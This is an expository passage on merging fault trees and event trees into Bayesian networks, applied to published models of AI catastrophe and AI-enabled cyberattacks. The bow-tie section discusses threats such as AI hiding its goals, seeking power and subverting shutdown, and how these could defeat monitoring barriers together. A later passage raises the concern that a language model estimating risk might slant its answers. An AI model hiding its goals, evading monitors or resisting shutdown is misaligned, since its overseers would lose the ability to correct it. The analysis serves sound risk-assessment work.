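Bearfield and Marsh (2005), in *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks*, make a node for each question in the event tree, with a state for each possible answer, and a node for the final outcome. They draw an arrow from each question to every later question and to the outcome, then remove the arrows that make no difference. An arrow between two questions makes no difference if the later question has the same branch probabilities whatever the answer to the earlier one. In the technology example, the safeguards fail with probability 0.8 after early arrival and 0.2 after late arrival, so the arrow from arrival to safeguards stays.

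The remaining arrows show which branch probabilities depend on earlier answers. This is hard to see in an event tree, and Bearfield and Marsh have met inexperienced users who did not realise that branch probabilities are conditional. Their example was an event tree for trains that derail on an urban railway. It had seven questions, which allow up to 21 arrows between them, but the network needed only one, from whether carriages fall on their side to whether the train hits a structure beside the line.

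The network has so few arrows partly because event trees skip questions that cannot affect the outcome. The analyst can give a skipped question any probability, and Bearfield and Marsh choose whichever value lets them remove an arrow. This doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes, but it can give wrong answers when someone reasons backward from effects to causes. In the technology example, the tree does not ask about safeguards if the technology never arrives. If an analyst fills this gap with a probability of 0 that the safeguards fail, learning that they fail implies an 80% chance of early arrival. Filling it with 0.5 implies a 32% chance, although the probability of catastrophe is the same. Anyone who wants to reason backward should therefore fill such gaps carefully, or add a third answer such as "never tested".

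Bearfield and Marsh also asked the derailment tree's author which conditions had influenced the probabilities, and added these conditions, such as track curvature, as nodes. At more than 15 miles per hour, a derailed train had a 29% chance of staying within its track's limits on a severe curve and a 75% chance on straight track. Only the 29% was in the original tree, and its author supplied the 75% by judgement. In *Generalizing event trees using Bayesian networks* (2008), Marsh and Bearfield later replaced several event trees for different locations with a single model of this kind.

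Some of these conditions can also affect whether a train derails. The 2005 model left this out because it started from the derailment, and Bearfield and Marsh warned that its risk estimate could be wrong as a result. To correct this, an analyst has to join the model of what follows a derailment to a model of what causes one.

### Merging the trees

If a condition appears in both trees, the joined network should have one node for it. For example, Barrett and Baum include the condition that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is possible in both an event tree and their fault tree. An analyst who kept both copies, each with a probability of 0.9, would count the same doubt twice by multiplying them to get 0.81.

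In the technology example, the fault tree contains the event "the technology exists", and the event tree branches on when it arrives. A single node for arrival, with the states early, late and never, can replace both. Safeguard failure also appears in both trees, so it also becomes one node.

```
         Arrival (early, late or never)
          |             |            |
          v             v            v
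       Misuse       Accident     Safeguards fail
          |             |            |
          v             v            |
         Misuse or accident          |
                  |                  |
                  v                  v
                     Catastrophe
```

The catastrophe happens if the safeguards fail and there is either misuse or an accident. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.35 if the technology arrives early and 0.05 if it arrives late, because after early arrival people have less experience with the technology and use it for more of the period. The arrival time does not affect misuse.

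| Arrival | Probability | Misuse | Accident | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Late | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Never in the period | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Early and late arrival are equally likely, so the average probabilities are the same as before. If the technology arrives, there is still a 0.2 chance of an accident, a 0.28 chance of misuse or an accident, and a 0.5 chance that the safeguards fail. The fault tree uses only these averages, so it still gives 0.4 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.056.

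To calculate the correct answer, the analyst treats early and late arrival separately. The probability of misuse or an accident is 1 − 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.415 after early arrival and 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145 after late arrival. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

0.2 × 0.415 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.145 × 0.2 = 0.0664 + 0.0058 ≈ 0.072.

In 10,000 possible worlds, the numbers are as follows:

| | Early | Late | Never | All |
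|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Misuse or accident | 830 | 290 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Safeguards fail | 1,600 | 400 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Both, so there is a catastrophe | 664 | 58 | 0 | 722 |

The fault tree would predict 560 catastrophes, which is 162 too few because accidents and failed safeguards tend to occur in the same worlds. In research on railway accidents, Bearfield calls such a coincidence of bad conditions a "risk hotspot".

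In the network, the probability that the technology arrived early, given a catastrophe, is 0.0664/0.0722, or 92%. The event tree gave a probability of only 80% that it arrived early, given that the safeguards fail, because the tree did not include accidents.

Suppose a government now delays the technology, which moves half the probability of early arrival to late arrival. The risk falls to

0.1 × 0.415 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.145 × 0.2 ≈ 0.042.

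The separate fault tree still gives 0.056, since the technology is as likely as before to exist by the end of the period. Recalculating the averages in the fault tree would change the probabilities that apply if the technology arrives to 0.125 for an accident and 0.35 for failed safeguards. The tree would then give 0.030, which is too low because it would still treat accidents and failed safeguards as independent.

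*Reliability analysis with Bayesian networks* (Zwirglmaier, 2016) combines an event tree for a ship on course to hit a platform with two fault trees, one for why people on the ship might not notice the danger and one for why people on the platform might not. If fog could hide the danger from both, the analyst would add a node for fog with an arrow into each fault tree. *Combining Static/Dynamic Fault Trees and Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks* also deals with dependence between fault trees, and proposes a network for cases in which the usual ways of combining the trees do not give an exact answer.

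### Hybrid causal logic

An organisation that already has large fault trees and software for calculating them may not want to convert them all into a Bayesian network. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment* (Wang, 2007) describes a method that keeps the trees and adds a Bayesian network beneath them. Event trees or similar diagrams represent the possible accidents, fault trees represent the technical failures, and the network represents human and organisational causes. The network supplies probabilities for basic events in the fault trees or for branches of the event trees.

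The difficulty is that one node in the network may affect several basic events. Wang gives an example with two basic events that share a cause. We can call the events a pump failure and a valve failure, and the cause bad maintenance. Bad maintenance has a probability of 1%. If maintenance is bad, the pump fails with probability 90% and the valve with probability 40%. Otherwise, each fails with probability 5%. Overall, the pump has a 5.85% chance of failing and the valve 5.35%. If an analyst copied these two numbers into an AND gate, the gate would give a 0.31% chance that both fail.

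One of Wang's methods avoids this by going through the basic events in order. The program takes the probability of a pump failure, 5.85%, from the network and then enters that failure as evidence. This raises the probability of bad maintenance from 1% to about 15%, and therefore the probability of a valve failure to 10.4%. Multiplying 5.85% by 10.4% gives a 0.61% probability that both fail, almost twice the careless answer. An earlier method attached a separate network to each basic event, but these networks could not share nodes, so the method could not have represented the effect of bad maintenance on both the pump and the valve.

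In the technology example, an analyst could keep the fault tree and put the arrival time in a network beneath it, with arrows from it to accidents and safeguards. The answer would again be 7.2%. Hybrid causal logic makes most sense for nuclear plants or airlines, where people have already spent years building and checking the trees. Most models of global catastrophe are small and new, so there is less to preserve and a single network is simpler.

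Dividing a large network into modules also saves work. Mohan and colleagues built their model of a nuclear plant both as a single network and as modules, and the modular version needed half the memory and less than a quarter of the running time. But each module passes on only the overall probabilities of its outputs, so the model can lose the dependence between them. In the technology example, the answer would go back to 5.6% if a module for arrival passed on only a 0.2 chance of an accident and a 0.5 chance that the safeguards fail. Mohan and colleagues therefore advise against separating parts that strongly depend on one another. Analysts who do separate them should check the result against a single network.

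### Updating on evidence

Once the network is complete, an analyst can enter any observation and recalculate the other probabilities. For example, if the technology has not arrived by the end of the early part of the period, the probability of late arrival rises to 0.25, as in the event tree, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 7.2% to about 0.7% (0.25 × 0.145 × 0.2).

Reasoning backward from a failure can change which part of a system looks weakest. Portinale and Bobbio modelled an industrial controller that processes a signal in three parallel channels and takes a majority vote. After 400,000 hours of operation, an input unit has a 10.6% chance of having failed, and an output unit has a 9.3% chance. If the whole controller has failed, the probabilities are 17.2% for an input unit and 20.4% for an output unit. A technician who went by the first pair of probabilities would therefore check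 the units in the wrong order. Output units become the likelier fault because each channel can also read the input units of the other channels, so a broken input unit does less harm.

Evidence about one cause can also change the probability of another. If the technology arrives in the example, there is a 10% chance of misuse. If investigators know that a catastrophe has happened, the probability of misuse rises to 28%, because something must have caused the catastrophe. If they then find that there was an accident, the probability falls back to 10%, because the accident is enough to explain the catastrophe. This is known as "explaining away".

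Engineers often draw a fault tree leading into an accident and an event tree leading out of it as a single diagram, called a bow-tie model. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013), in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, point out that analysts find it hard to update this diagram with evidence from near misses, which are smaller incidents that could have led to an accident. In a Bayesian network, analysts can add nodes for the underlying conditions that near misses reveal.

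For example, suppose a technology causes an accident in a given year with a probability of either 10% or 40%, and its safeguards fail to contain an accident with a probability of either 10% or 50%. The analyst considers the two values in each pair equally likely. The chance of an uncontained accident next year is then 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. If an accident happens and the safeguards contain it, this is evidence that the safeguards are good, so the estimated chance that they fail drops from 30% to 24%. It is also evidence that accidents are common, so the estimated chance of an accident rises from 25% to 34%. The overall risk rises slightly, to 8.3%. With other numbers it could have fallen, so people who always treat a near miss as a warning, or always as reassurance, will sometimes be wrong.

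### Observing and intervening

Making something happen changes the probabilities in a network differently from learning that it has happened. If a plumber finds a stuck valve in a water heater, the house probably has hard water, and the chance that the heater will overheat rises from 5% to 12.2%. But if the plumber jams the valve on purpose, the jam is no evidence of hard water, and the chance of overheating stays at 5%.

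The same distinction matters for policy. These are the 4,000 worlds in the example in which the technology arrives:

| | Safeguards work | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 400 | 1,600 |
| Late arrival | 1,600 | 400 |
| Worlds with an accident | 220 | 580 |
| Share with an accident | 11% | 29% |

In this model, the safeguards determine whether an accident becomes a catastrophe, but have no effect on whether an accident happens. The last row shows fewer accidents where the safeguards work because most of those worlds have late arrival. If a government made the safeguards work in all 4,000 worlds, 20% of them would still have an accident.

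To calculate the effect of an intervention, the analyst fixes the node at its new value and deletes the arrows that point to it. Here, this means setting "safeguards fail" to "no" and deleting the arrow from arrival, so that working safeguards are no longer evidence of late arrival. The arrows out of the node stay, because the intervention can still affect the nodes they point to.

This gives the right answer only if the arrows run from causes to effects, as Bearfield and Marsh intend theirs to. Data alone may not reveal the direction. Zwirglmaier generated 500 artificial observations from a known network about avalanches and had a computer reconstruct the network from them. The reconstructed network correctly showed that season and slope influence avalanches, but it missed the influence of vegetation. It also connected slope and vegetation, but with the arrow backward. An analyst who used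 the reconstructed network to study interventions would conclude that cutting down trees changes how steep a mountain is. That error is easy to spot, but it is harder to tell whether international tension causes an arms race or the other way around.

### Adding decisions

An analyst can turn the network into an influence diagram by adding nodes for decisions, such as the interventions in ASI-PATH, and nodes for the value of outcomes. Barrett and Baum note that the possible actions are often infinite, so the analyst must choose a few that each represent an important class, such as not developing ASI or researching how to make it safe.

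In the technology example, suppose a government can delay the technology, as before, or fund safety research. If the technology arrives early, the research reduces the safeguards' chance of failure from 0.8 to 0.5. These policies were equally good in the event tree, but delay is better in the joined network because late arrival also means fewer accidents.

The government also has to consider the costs. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, delay costs 20 and research costs 10.

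| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Cost of policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.2% | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Delay | 4.2% | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| Research | 4.7% | 47 | 10 | 57 |
| Both | 2.9% | 29 | 30 | 59 |

Research alone has the lowest total, although delay reduces the risk more. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the government should do both. The choice therefore depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, which the probabilities don't measure.

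An influence diagram can also show whether it is worth paying for more information. Wang gives the example of a company deciding whether to drill for oil, where a test might change the decision but costs money. Suppose the government could buy a perfect forecast of whether the technology will arrive early if nobody intervenes. It would then adopt both policies if the answer was yes and neither if it was no. The expected cost of the policies would fall from 30 to 6, because the government would need them in only a fifth of cases. The total would be 29 + 6 = 35, which is 22 less than the best total without a forecast, so the forecast is worth up to 22 units.

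### Tables that are too large

A Bayesian network can have thousands of nodes, and Wang mentions one for medical diagnosis with more than 4,000. A node with many arrows pointing to it is a bigger problem. With ten yes-or-no inputs, its table has 1,024 rows, and for a catastrophe an expert would have to estimate the probabilities in most of them without data.

A common solution is the **noisy-OR** model, which is an OR gate whose inputs do not always produce the output. Each cause i that is present produces the effect with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. There is also a small "leak" probability, p₀, that something not in the model produces it. The probability of the effect is

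P = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

in which the analyst includes only the causes that are present. Ten causes then need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

For example, suppose budget cuts make the safeguards fail with probability 0.3, staff shortages make them fail with probability 0.2, and the leak is 0.05. With both budget cuts and staff shortages, the safeguards fail with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 47%.

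Portinale and Bobbio use noisy-OR for a controller with two power supplies. Normally the controller fails if both supplies fail. If it can borrow a spare supply from other systems, and the spare is available 30% of the time, losing both main supplies causes a failure with probability 0.7 instead of 1. An ordinary gate cannot represent this probability. The disadvantage of noisy-OR is that minimal cut sets no longer have a clear meaning, because losing both main supplies may not cause a failure.

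Noisy-OR is wrong if the causes strengthen one another. For example, staff shortages might be harmless in most years but disastrous during budget cuts. The analyst can then group related causes under an intermediate node, a technique Zwirglmaier calls parent divorcing. If ten causes form two groups of five, and a yes-or-no node summarises each group, the tables have 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 rows. Experts can describe how the causes interact within each group. This works only if a single yes or no summarises five causes well enough.

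The analyst can also remove nodes. Zwirglmaier would keep a node only if it matters for the prediction, somebody could observe it, it makes dependence between other nodes easier to model, or people need to see its influence.

### Feedback

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, but many social processes do. In an arms race, for example, each country builds more weapons because the other does. A **dynamic Bayesian network** can represent this loop by including a copy of each variable for every time step, or time slice. One country's weapons this year then affect the other's next year, so the arrows always run forward in time.

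Suppose two companies are racing to develop a technology. Each year, each company cuts corners on safety with probability 0.1 if neither did so the year before, and with probability 0.6 if at least one did. If neither cut corners the year before the first, the probability that at least one does so in the first year is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It rises to 31% in the second year and 39% in the third, and eventually levels off at about 54%. A network without time slices that used 0.1 for both companies would give 19% for every year.

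Analysts can also use time slices to calculate dynamic fault trees, which take into account the order of failures. *A tool for automatically translating dynamic fault trees into dynamic bayesian networks* (Montani, Portinale and colleagues, 2006) presents software that does this conversion and compares its results with those of other programs. *RADYBAN* (Bobbio, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues, 2008) describes a tool that does the same kind of conversion.

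Using the same tables for every year keeps the number of judgements small, but it assumes that the race works the same way throughout, and usually also that each year depends only on the one before. Ten years of cutting corners might weaken a company's safety culture in a way that one year does not. The analyst can model this effect by adding a node for safety culture to each time slice, but experts then have to estimate how quickly that culture declines and recovers.

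### Evidence counted twice

An analyst can easily enter evidence that an expert has already taken into account. In the event tree, a promising prototype doubled the odds of late arrival to 2:3, or 40%. If the expert knew about the prototype and had already said 40%, entering it into the network would double the odds again, to 4:3, and raise the probability to 57%. To avoid this, the analyst should record the date of each judgement and what the expert knew at the time, then enter only evidence the expert did not have.

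Two observations can also have the same source. If one newspaper copies its story about the prototype from another, a network that treats the two reports as independent would count the same evidence twice. The analyst should instead draw an arrow from the first report to the second, or from a shared source to both.

A similar mistake can occur in the calculation. Some algorithms pass probabilities from node to node along the arrows. If two routes lead from one node to another, as they do from arrival to catastrophe, these algorithms can count the same information twice. Wang warns that this is especially serious when the probabilities are very small. One remedy is to fix the shared cause in each of its states, solve the network for each, and take the weighted average of the results. The calculation for early and late arrival used this method. Standard software has other exact methods that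 avoid double counting.

### Trees that do not match

Before merging two nodes, the analyst should check that they mean the same thing. One of Barrett and Baum's event trees gives the date of an "insight", a breakthrough that makes ASI possible. Their fault tree has a node for somebody building an ASI. These are different events, because people might make the breakthrough and not build an ASI, or they might build one through gradual progress without any breakthrough. The network therefore needs a separate node for "an ASI exists", with arrows from the breakthrough, from gradual progress and from the decision to build it.

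The trees may also cover different periods. Suppose experts gave a 20% chance of an accident within ten years of the technology's arrival, but the joined network covers 25 years after arrival. If the yearly chance is constant, the probability over 25 years is 1 − 0.8^2.5, or about 43%. Leaving it at 20% would understate the risk by more than half. But if most accidents happen while the technology is new, 43% is too high, and the analyst should ask the experts again about the full 25 years.

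## What have combined models of AI catastrophe found?

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities in ASI-PATH, their fault tree for artificial superintelligence, but several later models include them. Three of these cover the period to 2070. The main results of two are probabilities of an existential catastrophe, about 2% and 9%. The main result of the third is a probability of about 13% that humans lose control of advanced AI, which would not always lead to an existential catastrophe. Another group has modelled cyberattacks, which do less damage, but there is more data on them.

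### Early models of existential risk

Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a project by David Manheim and colleagues, began with a conceptual model. Later work added numbers, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents the result, an influence diagram with about 150 elements built in the program Analytica.

The model is built around Carlsmith's steps towards AI permanently disempowering humanity. Users can enter their own probabilities for the steps, or use those of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate is a 9.15% chance of catastrophe by 2070. To show how much they disagree, the model fits a curve to their estimates. On this curve, about one expert in ten puts the risk above 17%, and one in twenty puts it above 27%. A few reviewers have no estimate because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps, so the curve covers only disagreement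 about the probabilities, not about the choice of steps.

Some sceptics find no specific flaw in Carlsmith's argument but still distrust it, because long, abstract arguments are often wrong in unexpected ways. The model allows for this with an "outside view", which relies on broad comparisons instead of a series of steps. One example is the idea that humanity could lose its place as the most powerful species. Users decide how strongly such comparisons point to a catastrophe and how much weight to give them. The model's main weakness is that both judgements come close to guessing the final answer directly.

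Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference rather than in AI, objected to multiplying a single chain of probabilities and built a Bayesian network instead. Most of its inputs come from estimates that AI experts and others had already published. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* gives these results for a catastrophe caused by misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI):

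| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
| Probability of catastrophe if AGI is built by then | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |
| Implied probability that AGI is built by then | 32% | 58% |

The last row, which is the first divided by the second, shows that the low figure for 2070 depends partly on AGI arriving late. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey implied a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. Using 60% instead of 32% would raise the risk by 2070 to about 3.2%, if nothing else changed. The two definitions of AGI may differ, and an earlier arrival would also leave more time for a catastrophe before 2070.

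Pilditch illustrates the case against simple chains with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible, and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if so. Multiplying these gives 24%. Now suppose that whether anybody builds it also depends on whether there is an incentive, which has a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, somebody builds it with probability 90% if there is an incentive and 5% if there is not. The answer is then

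0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168,

or about 17%. Pilditch concludes that leaving out the incentive caused an overestimate. But the new numbers imply a 56% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI, where the old ones said 80%. Somebody who believed both would be inconsistent. Finding the inconsistency is useful, but it does not show which number is right. Adding structure doesn't always lower the answer either. In the technology example, joining the two trees raised the risk from 5.6% to 7.2%.

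### A bow-tie model of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 presents a bow-tie model whose central event is that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. On the left are six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. On the right are six consequences, such as the collapse of infrastructure or human extinction, with barriers of their own. These are the most likely values for the left side:

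| Threat | Probability before barriers | Probability that all its barriers fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Humans can no longer correct AI's values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI subverts the means of shutting it down | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

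The six paths add up to 12.4%. The analysts gave each input a range and had a computer draw 1,000 sets of values, which produced a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is very narrow for an event that has never happened. Its narrowness mostly reflects assumptions about independence, though the analysts interpret it as a sign that the model is robust.

#### Why the interval is so narrow

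The simulation draws every input separately. If one threat gets a high value in a draw, some other threat will probably get a low one, so the errors tend to cancel out. For the same reason, the total of many dice is rarely close to its maximum.

Real errors would cancel out less. Somebody who underestimates how often AI will seek power may also underestimate how often it will deceive people, because both depend on how hard AI is to align. In the analysts' sensitivity test, setting all six threats to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest gives 17.9%, with the barriers unchanged. These are extremes, so they are not directly comparable with a 90% interval. If every input, including the barriers, moved together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%. The inputs are probably partly correlated, so a fair interval would lie between this one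 and the one that assumes independence.

The central estimate also assumes that the barriers fail independently, because the analysts multiply their failure probabilities. Three barriers stand between an AI that hides its goals and a loss of control: training it to accept correction, monitoring its internal workings, and general alignment techniques. An AI that can defeat one may well be able to defeat the others. In the worst case, all the barriers on a path fail whenever the most reliable one does, and the probabilities of the six paths would then add up to 38%.

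Another assumption pushes the result up, because the analysts add the probabilities of the six paths as if no two could occur together. If the paths were independent, the OR formula would give 11.8%, only slightly less than the 12.4% they report. But an AI that seeks power has reasons to hide its goals and resist being shut down, so three of the "threats" could be parts of one event that the model counts three times. If the six paths overlapped as much as possible, the total would be only 2.7%, the probability of the most likely path.

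#### Where the numbers came from

The analysts took their inputs from surveys, books and reports about AI risk, but had to infer many of them loosely. For example, they derived the 18% for power-seeking from a survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. They note that their sources contain no direct figure for several barriers.

Some inputs also seem to count the same safeguards twice, which would make the result too low. The threats' probabilities should ignore the barriers, but one of their sources is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI. That is an estimate of the final risk, so it presumably already allows for some precautions. The fifth threat is that an AI subverts the means of shutting it down, but the analysts still multiply its probability by the chance that "redundant kill switches" fail.

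The analysts point out that their result agrees with expert estimates. The agreement is weak support, because they used many of the same estimates as inputs.

#### A severity score that is not conditional

The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if humans lose control. The analysts conclude from this low score that the barriers on the right side would prevent about three quarters of the harm.

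This conclusion rests on a mistake. The calculation multiplies each consequence's severity by the probability that its barriers fail and by the probability that humans lose control, then adds up the six results. A score for what happens after a loss of control should leave out the second probability. Without it, the most likely values give a total of about 14. Multiplying 14 by the probability of losing control, 0.128, gives 1.8, close to the published score. The published score is therefore low because losing control is fairly unlikely in the model, not because the later barriers work well.

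A score of 14 makes no sense on a scale that ends at 10. The formula produces it by adding the severities of consequences that can happen together. The probabilities behind the score are more informative, and they imply that the model's later barriers usually fail to prevent a disaster. If the six consequences are independent, a loss of control has an 85% chance of leading to at least one of them and a 66% chance of leading to at least one with a severity of 9 or 10.

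### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, describe a general method for estimating risks from AI. They chose cyberattacks to test it because criminals already attack computers often enough to leave data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to build nine models. These models estimate economic damage per year, not the probability of one great catastrophe.

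Each model covers a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. The categories allow hundreds of combinations, and the team chose nine that were realistic, differed from one another and were mostly common in the past. Examples are amateurs sending fraudulent emails and criminal groups holding a small company's data to ransom. The formula for each scenario is

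expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Because the four factors multiply, small increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 120 groups, 12 attempts, 7% and $1.1 million, the expected damage more than doubles, to about $111 million.

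The model calculates the attack's probability of success by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its required steps. If a step can be done in more than one way, the alternatives go under an OR gate, or under a "choice" gate if the attacker can try only one. These fragments of fault trees and event trees sit inside a Bayesian network.

#### The baseline and the effect of AI

The team first estimates each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using crime statistics, reports of past attacks and a specialist's review. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it gave to one specialist, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single test with one person.

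Next, the researchers estimate how the factors change as AI improves, using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. The researchers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose five, ranging from easy to hard. For each chosen task, they ask experts to estimate a factor's value if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI could solve.

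The answers form a conditional probability table with a row for each level of ability. Suppose attackers complete a step 20% of the time without AI, and the experts estimate that this would rise to 25% with an AI that can solve the second task and 40% with one that can solve the fourth. When a company tests a new AI, an analyst can look up its row without asking the experts again. The benchmark score is also a common parent of several steps, so it represents part of the dependence between them.

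The lookup's accuracy depends on how closely the benchmark relates to the crime. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI can deceive people, for example, so the researchers had to guess this ability from hacking tasks. AI systems also don't all solve tasks in the same order. If one solves the fourth task but fails the second, no row fits it exactly.

#### What the cyber models found

The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could solve every benchmark task would increase it much further. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so AI seems to increase both the number of attacks and their quality. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

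The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so "seven out of nine" does not mean that AI makes about 78% of cybercrime worse. The largest increase for the AI of 2025 was for fraudulent emails from amateurs. This is plausible because AI can write convincing personal messages, but the estimate depends on that ability, which the benchmarks do not measure.

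In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the estimators thought current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. The way they expressed uncertainty could also lower the mean damage even when they expected AI to make attacks more costly. For example, the baseline might put the most likely cost of an attack at $1 million, with a 10% chance that it is $20 million, for a mean of $2.9 million. If an estimator then judges that AI would raise the most likely cost to $1.2 million, with a range from $1 million to $1.4 million, the mean drops to $1.2 million.

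Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out how defenders would respond, which could make the damage estimates too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the total too low. Within each scenario, an OR gate covers only the listed alternatives, without the "leak" probability that a noisy-OR model uses for unlisted causes.

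### Language models in place of experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransom attacks on small companies. That scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced up to 50 questions in each of two rounds. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

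For each estimate, the language model first works out what an AI that can solve the benchmark task could do in a real attack. It then proposes a range, checks it for overconfidence, considers what its numbers would imply in practice, and gives a final answer with reasons. One human specialist reviewed all the results for implausible values.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, they compared as follows:

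| | Nine human experts | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | Used as the standard | Within 6% of the humans on average, never more than 15% away |
| Attackers, attempts and damage | Higher, with much disagreement | Up to 70% lower |
| Total risk as benchmark tasks get harder | Always rises | Sometimes falls |
| Uncertainty as AI improves | Grows | No clear pattern |

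Although the simulated experts' probabilities closely matched the humans', the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large. This can happen because the model multiplies its estimates. If the simulated experts' values for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, their total would be 0.3³, or about 3%, of the humans' total, even with the same probability of success. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

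It is less clear that the humans were right, since no one has measured the true values. One gave a value for an attack with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In other tests, the language model could tell hard tasks from easy ones, its estimates changed sensibly when the researchers described a stronger attacker or defender, and it gave similar answers when they used either benchmark to describe the same AI. Its estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts but not those of a second group. These tests show that the estimates are fairly consistent, but they could still all be wrong by the same factor.

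The opinions of five personas are not independent, because the same language model writes all of them. The simulated experts disagreed less than the humans did, and letting them see one another's estimates brought no clear improvement.

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the tool that estimates the risk is the kind of system that poses it. A more capable language model might detect that it is being used in a risk assessment and slant its answers. They also cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models are unreliable on subjects their training data cover poorly, and that different models give inconsistent answers. Policymakers may distrust such estimates even if they are accurate. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for producing a first set of numbers quickly, so that human experts can concentrate on the few that matter most.

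### Tracing risks in both directions

SaferAI's team begins by choosing scenarios, so it can miss dangers that nobody thought of. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI, try to search more systematically. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, the assessor goes through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it has access to, and asks how each could lead to harm. The assessor considers weaknesses as well as strengths, because an AI could help a poisoner if it understands chemistry well or give a worker dangerous advice if it understands chemistry badly.

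The assessor then traces each path forward from the system to a harm, as in an event tree, and backward from possible harms to the features of the system that would allow them, as in a fault tree. Each search can reveal gaps in the other. For example, if the assessor finds by working backward that an AI could cause a power cut only with access to a control system, but did not consider such access when working forward, the forward search has a gap.

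According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario:

P(capability exists) × P(somebody misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm, if somebody misuses it)

The formula fits crime better than it fits accidents or an AI that acts against its users' wishes, for which the middle term would have to change. Assessors choose the numbers by judgement, and the results are broad ranges instead of exact probabilities. If an assessor puts the first term between 10% and 100%, and each of the others between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%. This range reflects the assessor's uncertainty, but it may be too wide to help a company decide whether to release its AI.

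The method produces a report card for a particular AI system rather than a general probability of catastrophe, so its results can't be compared with the 2%, 9% or 13%. Murray and colleagues think its main drawback is that it may produce more scenarios than anyone can analyse. Their own method has only nine scenarios, which is manageable but leaves out most of the possibilities.

### Estimating damage or setting a threshold

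In a September 2026 paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with an earlier Bayesian network proposed by Krystal Jackson and co-authors. The network also models cyberattacks that use AI, but it is meant to show when the risk has become high enough for a company or government to act, for example by delaying a release or ordering an audit.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Network for setting thresholds |
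|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much damage would this kind of attack do? | Has the risk crossed an agreed limit? |
| Structure | A separate model for each scenario, with the steps of the attack | One network of the conditions that affect the overall threat |
| Defences | Stay as they were in the baseline | Have their own nodes, so the analyst can change them |
| Result | A range for the expected yearly damage | The probability that the threat crosses the limit |
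| Main difficulty | Missing scenarios | Large probability tables with little data to fill them |

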